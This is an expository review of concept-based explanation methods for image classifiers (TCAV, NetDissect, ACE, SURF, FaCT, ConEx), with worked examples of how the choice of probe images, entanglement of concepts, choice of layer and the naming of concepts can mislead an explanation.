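In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) explained one network with two sets of probe images, the images used to define or test the concepts. The network sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene, such as "bedroom" and "cornfield". The probe images came from ADE20K (19,733 photographs) and Pascal (10,103), in which people had labelled the objects and their parts. The network was trained on a third collection.

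The researchers began with a simple method that predicts the network's output from a weighted sum of the concept labels, using as few concepts as possible. The table shows the concepts with the largest weights for four of the ten scenes they picked at random.

| Scene | Concepts from ADE20K | Concepts from Pascal |
|---|---|---|
| Hockey arena | grandstand, goal, ice rink, scoreboard | plaything, road |
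| Cornfield | field, plant, sky, streetlight | tyre, sky, dog, water, signboard |
| Bedroom | bed, cup, tapestry, lamp, blind | bed, frame, wood, sofa, bedclothes |
| Tree farm | tree, hedge, land, path, pole | tree, tent, sheep, mountain, rock |

Dogs appear in 12% of the Pascal photographs but only 0.5% of those in ADE20K, so the program had far more chances in Pascal to connect dogs with cornfields. The method measures only correlations with labels, so the network may not respond to dogs at all.

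They then tried NetDissect, which labels individual units of the network. It compares the area where a unit is strongly active with the areas people have labelled, and gives the unit the label that overlaps best. Of 123 units, about half received very different labels from the two collections (the paper gives 60 in its main text and 69 in an appendix). One unit was a "pool table" unit according to ADE20K and a "horse" unit according to Pascal. Only 7 of the 69 units overlapped enough with both of their labels, so units that respond to two things can explain only a few of these differences. Many of the labels fitted loosely to begin with, however, because the method accepts any overlap above 0.04 out of 1.

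For TCAV, the researchers calculated two CAVs for each of 32 concepts, one from each collection. The CAVs detected their concepts well, with average scores of 0.92 and 0.88, where 0.5 is chance. Yet the two CAVs for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.08, or about 85 degrees apart. The similarity was 0.27 for "ceiling" and slightly negative for "rock". The layer has 512 units, and two random directions in a space of that size typically have a cosine within about 0.04 of zero. The CAVs were therefore only a little more alike than random directions.

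This result does not prove that either CAV was wrong. The weights of a linear classifier depend partly on the disturbances it has to cancel out, as Haufe and colleagues showed with brain recordings, so two classifiers can both detect ceilings with very different weights. Ramaswamy and colleagues compared only the directions, not the resulting TCAV scores. But a TCAV score is calculated by multiplying the gradient by the CAV, so there is little reason to expect CAVs this far apart to give the same score.

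Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend probe images that resemble the network's training images. To measure the resemblance, they retrained the network's last layer on each probe collection to reproduce the original predictions. The new predictions matched the original ones for 75.7% of the ADE20K photographs and 63.7% of the Pascal photographs, so even ADE20K was a poor match for the training images. Few large collections have concept labels, and developers tend to use whichever ones exist.

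The advice would be awkward for the ecologist who wants to know whether her classifier uses stripes. Her classifier learned from photographs taken by automatic cameras in a reserve, so following the advice, she would define "striped" with photographs from those cameras. But nearly everything striped in the reserve is a zebra, so these photographs would define "zebra" as much as "striped".

### A "striped" set full of animals

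To see how such examples affect the score, suppose a layer has two units. Stripes raise the first unit's activation by 1, and any animal raises the second's by 2. The program calculates the CAV by subtracting the average activations for the random pictures from those for the striped pictures, as *Visual-TCAV* does, and scales the result to length 1.

If 80% of the striped pictures and 10% of the random ones show animals, the averages are (1, 1.6) and (0, 0.2). The difference is (1, 1.4), and the CAV is (0.58, 0.81). The CAV is labelled "striped" but points more towards "animal".

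Now suppose the classifier ignores stripes and gives a higher "zebra" score to anything that looks like an animal, so the gradient is (0, 1) for every zebra. The table shows the TCAV scores for "striped" with three sets of examples.

| Animals among the striped pictures | Animals among the random pictures | CAV for "striped" | Derivative for every zebra | TCAV score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | (0.58, 0.81) | 0.81 | 1 |
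| 10% | 10% | (1, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| 0% | 10% | (0.98, −0.20) | −0.20 | 0 |

With the first set, the score makes stripes appear to always help the classifier recognise a zebra, although they have no effect. With the last set, which contains only shirts and awnings, the derivative makes stripes appear to make "zebra" less likely. The random pictures contain a few animals and the striped ones contain none, so the CAV points slightly away from "animal". A CAV from a trained linear classifier can reflect the same imbalance, though not always as strongly.

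Repeating the calculation with new random pictures, as Kim and colleagues recommend, would not expose the problem. Each new batch would also contain about 10% animals, so the first score would be close to 1 every time and easily pass the statistical test. The test only checks whether the score depends on a particular batch of random pictures, so a person has to look through the examples and notice that most of them have legs.

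### Layers and tangled concepts

*Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) calls this problem entanglement and gives the example of a CAV labelled "striped" that also encodes "red". The paper defines a CAV for one concept as entangled with another concept if all images of the second concept lie further along the CAV than images without that concept. A TCAV score for "striped" would then include the effect of "red" without the user knowing.

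They suggest calculating CAVs for related concepts and comparing their directions. The CAVs for "striped" and "animal" should be roughly at right angles, with a cosine near 0. In the example, the CAV made from striped animals has a cosine of 0.81 with the one for "animal", a clear warning. But the ecologist gets this warning only if she thinks to make a CAV for "animal". If her striped pictures were also mostly outdoor pictures, she would need one for "outdoors" too, and she could never list every concept that might need checking.

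The choice of layer causes a different difficulty. Suppose $f$ is the part of the network between two layers, and $a_1$ and $a_2$ are an image's activations in the earlier and the later one. Nicolson and colleagues call the CAVs $v_1$ and $v_2$ consistent if, for every image,

$$f(a_1 + v_1) = a_2 + v_2.$$

Concept activation vectors (CAVs) are consistent across layers if adding the concept in the earlier layer, as $v_1$, has the same effect as adding it in the later one, as $v_2$. A single ReLU between the layers can prevent this. Suppose $v_1$ is 1. If an image's activation is 2, adding $v_1$ raises the output from 2 to 3, but if the activation is −3, the output stays at zero. To match, $v_2$ would have to be 1 for the first image and 0 for the second. Nicolson and colleagues conclude that CAVs cannot be consistent across layers, so scores from two layers may differ without either being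 a mistake. They recommend reporting several layers, which is more honest than reporting one, but somebody then has to decide what to conclude when "striped" scores 0.9 in one layer and 0.4 in the next.

CAVs can also depend on position. If all the striped examples have their stripes on the left, the CAV may represent "stripes on the left". A researcher can make one CAV for each side to test whether the classifier responds equally to both.

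To study these effects, Nicolson and colleagues created Elements, a collection of artificial images in which they control the colour, shape, texture and position of every object. They also reran a published analysis of a skin-cancer classifier, where entangled concepts made the results uninterpretable and the choice of contrasting images substantially changed what a CAV meant. They list nine papers that would have benefited from a check for entanglement, including the study by Ramaswamy and colleagues.

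### When a bathtub is harder to recognise than a bathroom

A person who explains "bathroom" by "bathtub" and "toilet" assumes that the network first detects these objects and then infers the room. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested whether the objects are easy enough to detect. They trained linear classifiers to recognise each concept from a network's activations and scored them by average precision, which is high when a classifier ranks photographs with the concept above those without it. They adjusted the score to make rare and common concepts comparable.

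The median score was 7.6% for the concepts, compared with 37.5% for the scenes. In a collection of bird photographs, it was 2.3% for properties of the birds and 65.9% for the species. "Bathroom" scored 43.3%, higher than all five concepts ranked most important by another method, IBD. Of these five, "toilet" scored 39.9% and "bathtub" only 11.1%.

Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that an explanation can be correct only if its concepts are easier to learn than the class. That seems too strong, because several weak clues can add up to a reliable one. If five detectors are each right 80% of the time and err independently, a majority vote is right 94% of the time. A network could therefore recognise bathrooms more reliably than any of the five fixtures it uses to identify them. Comparing how easily classes and concepts are learned also favours the classes, since the network had trained on scenes,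 whereas some concepts had little more than ten examples. The results better support the weaker claim that a high weight for "bathtub" does not show that the network has anything like a bathtub detector.

### Ticking off thirty-two concepts

Some methods use many concepts. NetDissect has a vocabulary of 1,197, and the simple weighted sum used 37 concepts to explain one "bedroom" prediction. Ramaswamy and colleagues recruited 125 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to find out how many concepts people can handle.

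Each worker saw a photograph and a list of 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and ticked the ones that were present. A program added up the weights of the ticked concepts for four possible scenes and displayed the totals. In the bedroom explanation, for example, "bed" has a weight of 4.2 and "windowpane" 0.8. If a photograph contains both, the total for "bedroom" should be 5.0, but it is only 0.8 if the worker overlooks the bed, and another scene may then have the highest total. Another group saw ten example photographs for each scene instead of concepts.

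| Explanation | Concepts present that people ticked | Median time per photograph | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 seconds | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 seconds | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 seconds | 63.6% |
| Example photographs | – | 11.6 seconds | 60.0% |

The researchers used only photographs for which the correct ticks led to the network's own answer. For the groups with concepts, they calculated the prediction from the ticks workers made while looking at each photograph. More than a third of these predictions were wrong, solely because the workers disagreed with the labels about what was in the picture.

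The slight advantage over example photographs is well within the variation between workers. Plain examples were also hard to outperform in the study by Sixt and colleagues.

Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend at most 32 concepts, mainly because 82% of the workers preferred explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts and only 6% preferred 64. Accuracy hardly changed between 8 and 32. The limit is therefore a sensible guide for lay readers, but the researchers note that a developer looking for a fault might accept a longer list.

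### Letting a program find the concepts

TCAV can test only the concepts that somebody thinks of. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) introduced ACE to remove this limit. ACE works in four steps.

1. The program takes about 50 photographs of one class and cuts each into segments of similar pixels, once coarsely into 15 segments, once into 50 and once into 80. The coarse cuts tend to capture whole objects, and the fine ones parts and textures. This gives about 7,250 segments per class.
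2. It stretches every segment to the size of a full photograph, ignoring its proportions, and runs it through a network.
3. It groups segments with similar activations in one of the later layers and discards those far from the centre of their group. Each remaining group is a concept.
4. It calculates a TCAV score for each concept.

For "police van", the lettering on the van was important but the asphalt beneath it was not. For "basketball", the most important concept was the players' jerseys, ahead of the ball. Ghorbani and colleagues then checked 50 of the training photographs and found jerseys in 48. Nobody had to suspect jerseys in advance, which is an advantage over TCAV. But the program supplied only a group of segments. People recognised jerseys in them, checked the training photographs, and would still have to decide whether a basketball classifier should depend on clothing.

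In another experiment, the researchers pasted segments from a class's four most important concepts in random places on a blank image. For 20 of the 100 classes they studied, including "zebra", the network classified more than 80% of these images correctly. This helps with the ecologist's disagreement with the engineer, because the scattered pieces of zebra skin have stripes but no zebra outline. The ecologist could say that the outline is not necessary, at least for this network, with more confidence than a TCAV score would allow, because the researchers changed the image and recorded how the network classified it. The network may still use the outline when there is one.

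ACE leaves several decisions to its user, such as how finely to segment the photographs and which layer to compare the segments in. Ghorbani and colleagues tried several layers before choosing one. The segmentation matters most, because ACE cannot find a concept that its segments fail to isolate, as happened with the hospital tag.

### What to call a group of patches

Ghorbani and colleagues tested whether people see the pictures in each group as belonging together. Thirty participants looked at six pictures at a time and tried to pick the one that did not fit, which guessing would achieve 17% of the time. They were right 99% of the time for ACE's concepts and 97% for concepts that people had labelled by hand. Scores on such tests depend heavily on how different the odd one out is, and laypeople did much worse on the similar test with CRAFT's image crops.

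Participants also chose between four segments of one concept and four random segments from the same class, and described their choice in one word. They picked the concept's segments 95.6% of the time. But on average only 56% of them used the most common word or a synonym, and 77% used one of the two most common words. For one group of segments, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head".

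Such differences matter when someone acts on the name. Given the same segments and the same score, a developer who wrote "person" might test the classifier on people seen from behind, while one who wrote "face" might test it on portraits. The ecologist and the engineer had the same problem with the bright patch on the zebra's flank, and cutting out the patch does not solve it.

Explaining many photographs takes much less looking with concepts than with saliency maps, which the ecologist would have to interpret separately for each photograph. Researchers commonly set ACE to find 25 concepts. If she looked at ten segments of each, she would see 250 small pictures and make 25 decisions, which would then apply to every zebra photograph she explained with these concepts. But if she called a group "stripes" when its segments had high contrast in common, she would misread every explanation that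 used it, and she might not notice the mistake from later photographs.

### Whether the concepts add up to the prediction

Even well-named concepts may not account for what the network does. Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, tested whether the information in an explanation is enough to reproduce the network's output. For each class $i$, their measure, SURF, adds up the amount of each concept in a photograph, $u_{i,k}$, multiplied by the concept's importance, $\alpha_{i,k}$:

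$$\hat y_i = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \alpha_{i,k}\, u_{i,k}.$$

If a photograph contains 2 units of "stripes" with an importance of 3 and 1 unit of "grass" with an importance of 0.5, the reconstructed "zebra" score is 2 × 3 + 1 × 0.5 = 6.5. If the network's score is 9, the explanation misses 2.5 of it. Kumar and Ahuja argue that the formula should be this simple because it represents the calculation a person must do in their head to get from the explanation to the prediction.

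They compare the real and reconstructed outputs for all classes, both as scores and as probabilities. The probability error is half the sum of the absolute differences between the real and reconstructed probabilities. If the network gives "zebra" 0.9 and "horse" 0.1, and the reconstruction gives 0.6 and 0.4, the error is 0.3, although "zebra" comes first in both.

A check compared SURF with two older measures on three explanations of known quality. The first was the best possible explanation of a network's last layer, which is the layer's own weights. The second replaced the importances with random numbers, and the third also replaced the concepts. One older measure gave the second explanation a perfect result because it does not use importances at all. Under the other, the completely random explanation reproduced the network's top class 97.6% of the time, and the perfect one only 9.0%. SURF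 ranked all three correctly.

The table shows the results for a network that sorts photographs of objects, with five concepts per class.

| Explanation | Error in probabilities | Top class reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Network's own weights | 0 | 100% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.195 | 99.2% |
| HU-MCD | 0.384 | 99.7% |
| MCD | 0.426 | 99.4% |
| ICE | 0.628 | 98.9% |
| CRAFT | 0.878 | 90.6% |
| ConceptSHAP | 0.882 | 6.3% |
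| CDISCO | 0.932 | 0.2% |
| Random concepts and importances | 0.883 | 1.3% |

A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a few active concepts out of a large set. MCD and HU-MCD describe a concept by several directions instead of one. CRAFT was no better than the random explanation when measured by the probability error, although it had helped people predict the husky classifier's answers better than any saliency map.

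These findings are compatible, because people predicting "husky" or "wolf" need only the most likely class, which CRAFT's concepts usually reproduced here. Kumar and Ahuja also note that most of the methods find the concepts for a class using only photographs of that class, so the concepts for "zebra" may give odd results on a photograph of a horse. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to CRAFT, because its importances measure shares of the variation in the output, and its inventors did not intend them as weights in a sum. But a reader who sees "stripes, importance 0.6" will probably treat the number as a weight, and the poor result is a fair warning against doing so.

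The researchers did not include ACE, and SURF applies only to a network's last layer. When they increased the number of concepts, the errors for MCD and HU-MCD fell and then levelled off, but several other methods barely improved or got worse. A longer list of concepts can therefore take more effort to read without explaining more about the network.

### A network that computes with its own concepts

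In *FaCT*, Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025) redesigned the network so that its concepts' contributions add up exactly to each class score, instead of reconstructing an existing network's output. A sparse autoencoder in the middle of the network turns the activations into concepts, and the later layers receive only the activations it rebuilds from those concepts. All the other layers are B-cos layers, which multiply their input by a table of weights that depends on that input. For any one image, the layers combine into a single multiplication, so each class score can be split into a sum of contributions from the concepts. In one photograph of a school bus, the concept "yellow" contributed 4.3% of the "school bus" score. The same multiplication traces each concept back to the pixels, giving a map for each one.

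The redesign lowered accuracy on ImageNet by less than 3 percentage points. When the researchers removed concepts in order of their contribution, the class score fell faster than with other measures of importance. This is good evidence that the contributions reflect what the network computes. But they don't show how the score would change if the photograph were different. Repainting the bus would change the weights as well as the amount of yellow, so the score might not fall by 4.3%. FaCT also explains only networks built in this way, so the ecologist couldn't use it on the classifier she already has.

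In one example, the network mistook a basketball photograph for volleyball. Four concepts contributed to both classes, and Parchami-Araghi and colleagues describe them as a ball, jerseys, people wearing shirts, and limbs. They also had a program suggest three names for each concept by matching it to common English words. The best suggestions were "rugby" for the people in shirts and "flexible" for the limbs. Somebody had to choose these from the three, and a reader who saw only "flexible" would hardly have thought of limbs.

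To measure whether a concept responds to similar things in different photographs, the researchers considered using parts that people had outlined by hand. But the outlines left out some of the network's concepts, such as ships' masts, so they used DINOv2, a separate vision network, to measure how similar the highlighted areas were. FaCT's concepts were more consistent by this measure, scoring 0.37 against 0.09 for the individual channels of an ordinary B-cos network. The method can assess concepts that nobody has labelled, but it depends on how DINOv2 measures similarity, which nobody has fully explained either.

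Thirty-eight volunteers rated how interpretable the concepts were on a scale from 1 to 5, and they rated FaCT's concepts clearly higher than the channels. Each concept appeared as ten photographs, which some people saw with maps and others without. Early-layer concepts that had done badly without maps were rated about half a point higher with them. Part of this rise is to be expected, since some of the concepts chosen for their low ratings will have been rated low by chance. The rise was much larger for a few concepts, such as 2.5 points for an upward curve, which is hard to find in ten whole photographs unless something marks it. The ratings measure whether people felt they understood a concept, and nobody had to show that they were right.

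### Concepts that start with a name

*ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) avoids the naming problem by naming concepts before looking for them in photographs. The language model GPT-4o lists visual properties for each class, and a second program searches the photographs for regions that fit each phrase. For "golden retriever", the list included "floppy ears" and "black nose", but also "friendly expression". ConEx keeps a concept if it appears in at least 15% of the class's photographs and the regions cover enough of the object. It then calculates a CAV from these regions alone, which excludes the background.

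To explain how a network classified a photograph, ConEx multiplies two maps for each concept. One shows where the network's activations resemble the concept, and the other, an LRP map, shows which parts of the photograph contributed to the class score. The product is bright only where both maps are. ConEx also covers the concept's region, measures how much the class's probability falls, and uses that drop as the concept's weight in a final map. A viewer can therefore see, for example, that "yellow beak" mattered to the label "hornbill", and where the beak is.

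GPT-4o now generates the concepts instead of the ecologist, but its list also has gaps. The list describes what a wolf looks like, so it is unlikely to include snow, let alone a source tag. If it did include snow, that concept would probably fail the second condition, because snow lies beside the animal, not on it. Elisha and colleagues suggest that concepts people recognise may reduce the influence of misleading correlations on an explanation. For a classifier that relies on snow, this reduction would be a fault, because the explanation would look sensible but omit the actual reason for the classification.

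A study with 58 participants compared ConEx with ACE and MCD. Each participant saw a photograph with one concept highlighted and five groups of example pictures, and picked the group that matched. Participants also marked which groups they could recognise and described those in one or two words. A program turned the descriptions into word vectors (lists of numbers that are similar for words used in similar contexts) and calculated their average cosine similarity.

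| Method | Matching group chosen | Concepts people recognised | Similarity of descriptions of the same concept | Similarity of descriptions of different concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 58.5% | 49.5% | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| MCD | 34.3% | 62.3% | 0.47 | 0.39 |
| ConEx | 72.1% | 70.5% | 0.52 | 0.28 |

People's descriptions of the same concept should be more similar than their descriptions of different concepts. The gap in similarity is 0.24 for ConEx, 0.07 for ACE and 0.08 for MCD. With the two older methods, ACE and MCD, people who described the same concept agreed little more than people who described different concepts of the same class. ConEx's larger gap makes sense because the regions in each of its concepts had all matched one phrase.

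The figures need some caution. Participants could pick up to three groups, so guessing might succeed 20% to 60% of the time, depending on how the researchers counted multiple picks. The similarity scores leave out the concepts people could not recognise, about half of ACE's and three in ten of ConEx's. Word vectors are a rough measure of agreement, since opposites such as "left" and "right" often appear in similar sentences and get similar vectors.

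Elisha and colleagues compared the participants' descriptions with one another, but not with the phrases from GPT-4o. Participants could therefore have agreed with one another but not with the label, for example if most had written "face" for a concept that ConEx labels "black nose". Even if they had agreed on "black nose", that would not show whether the network responds to the colour, the wet shine or the round shape.
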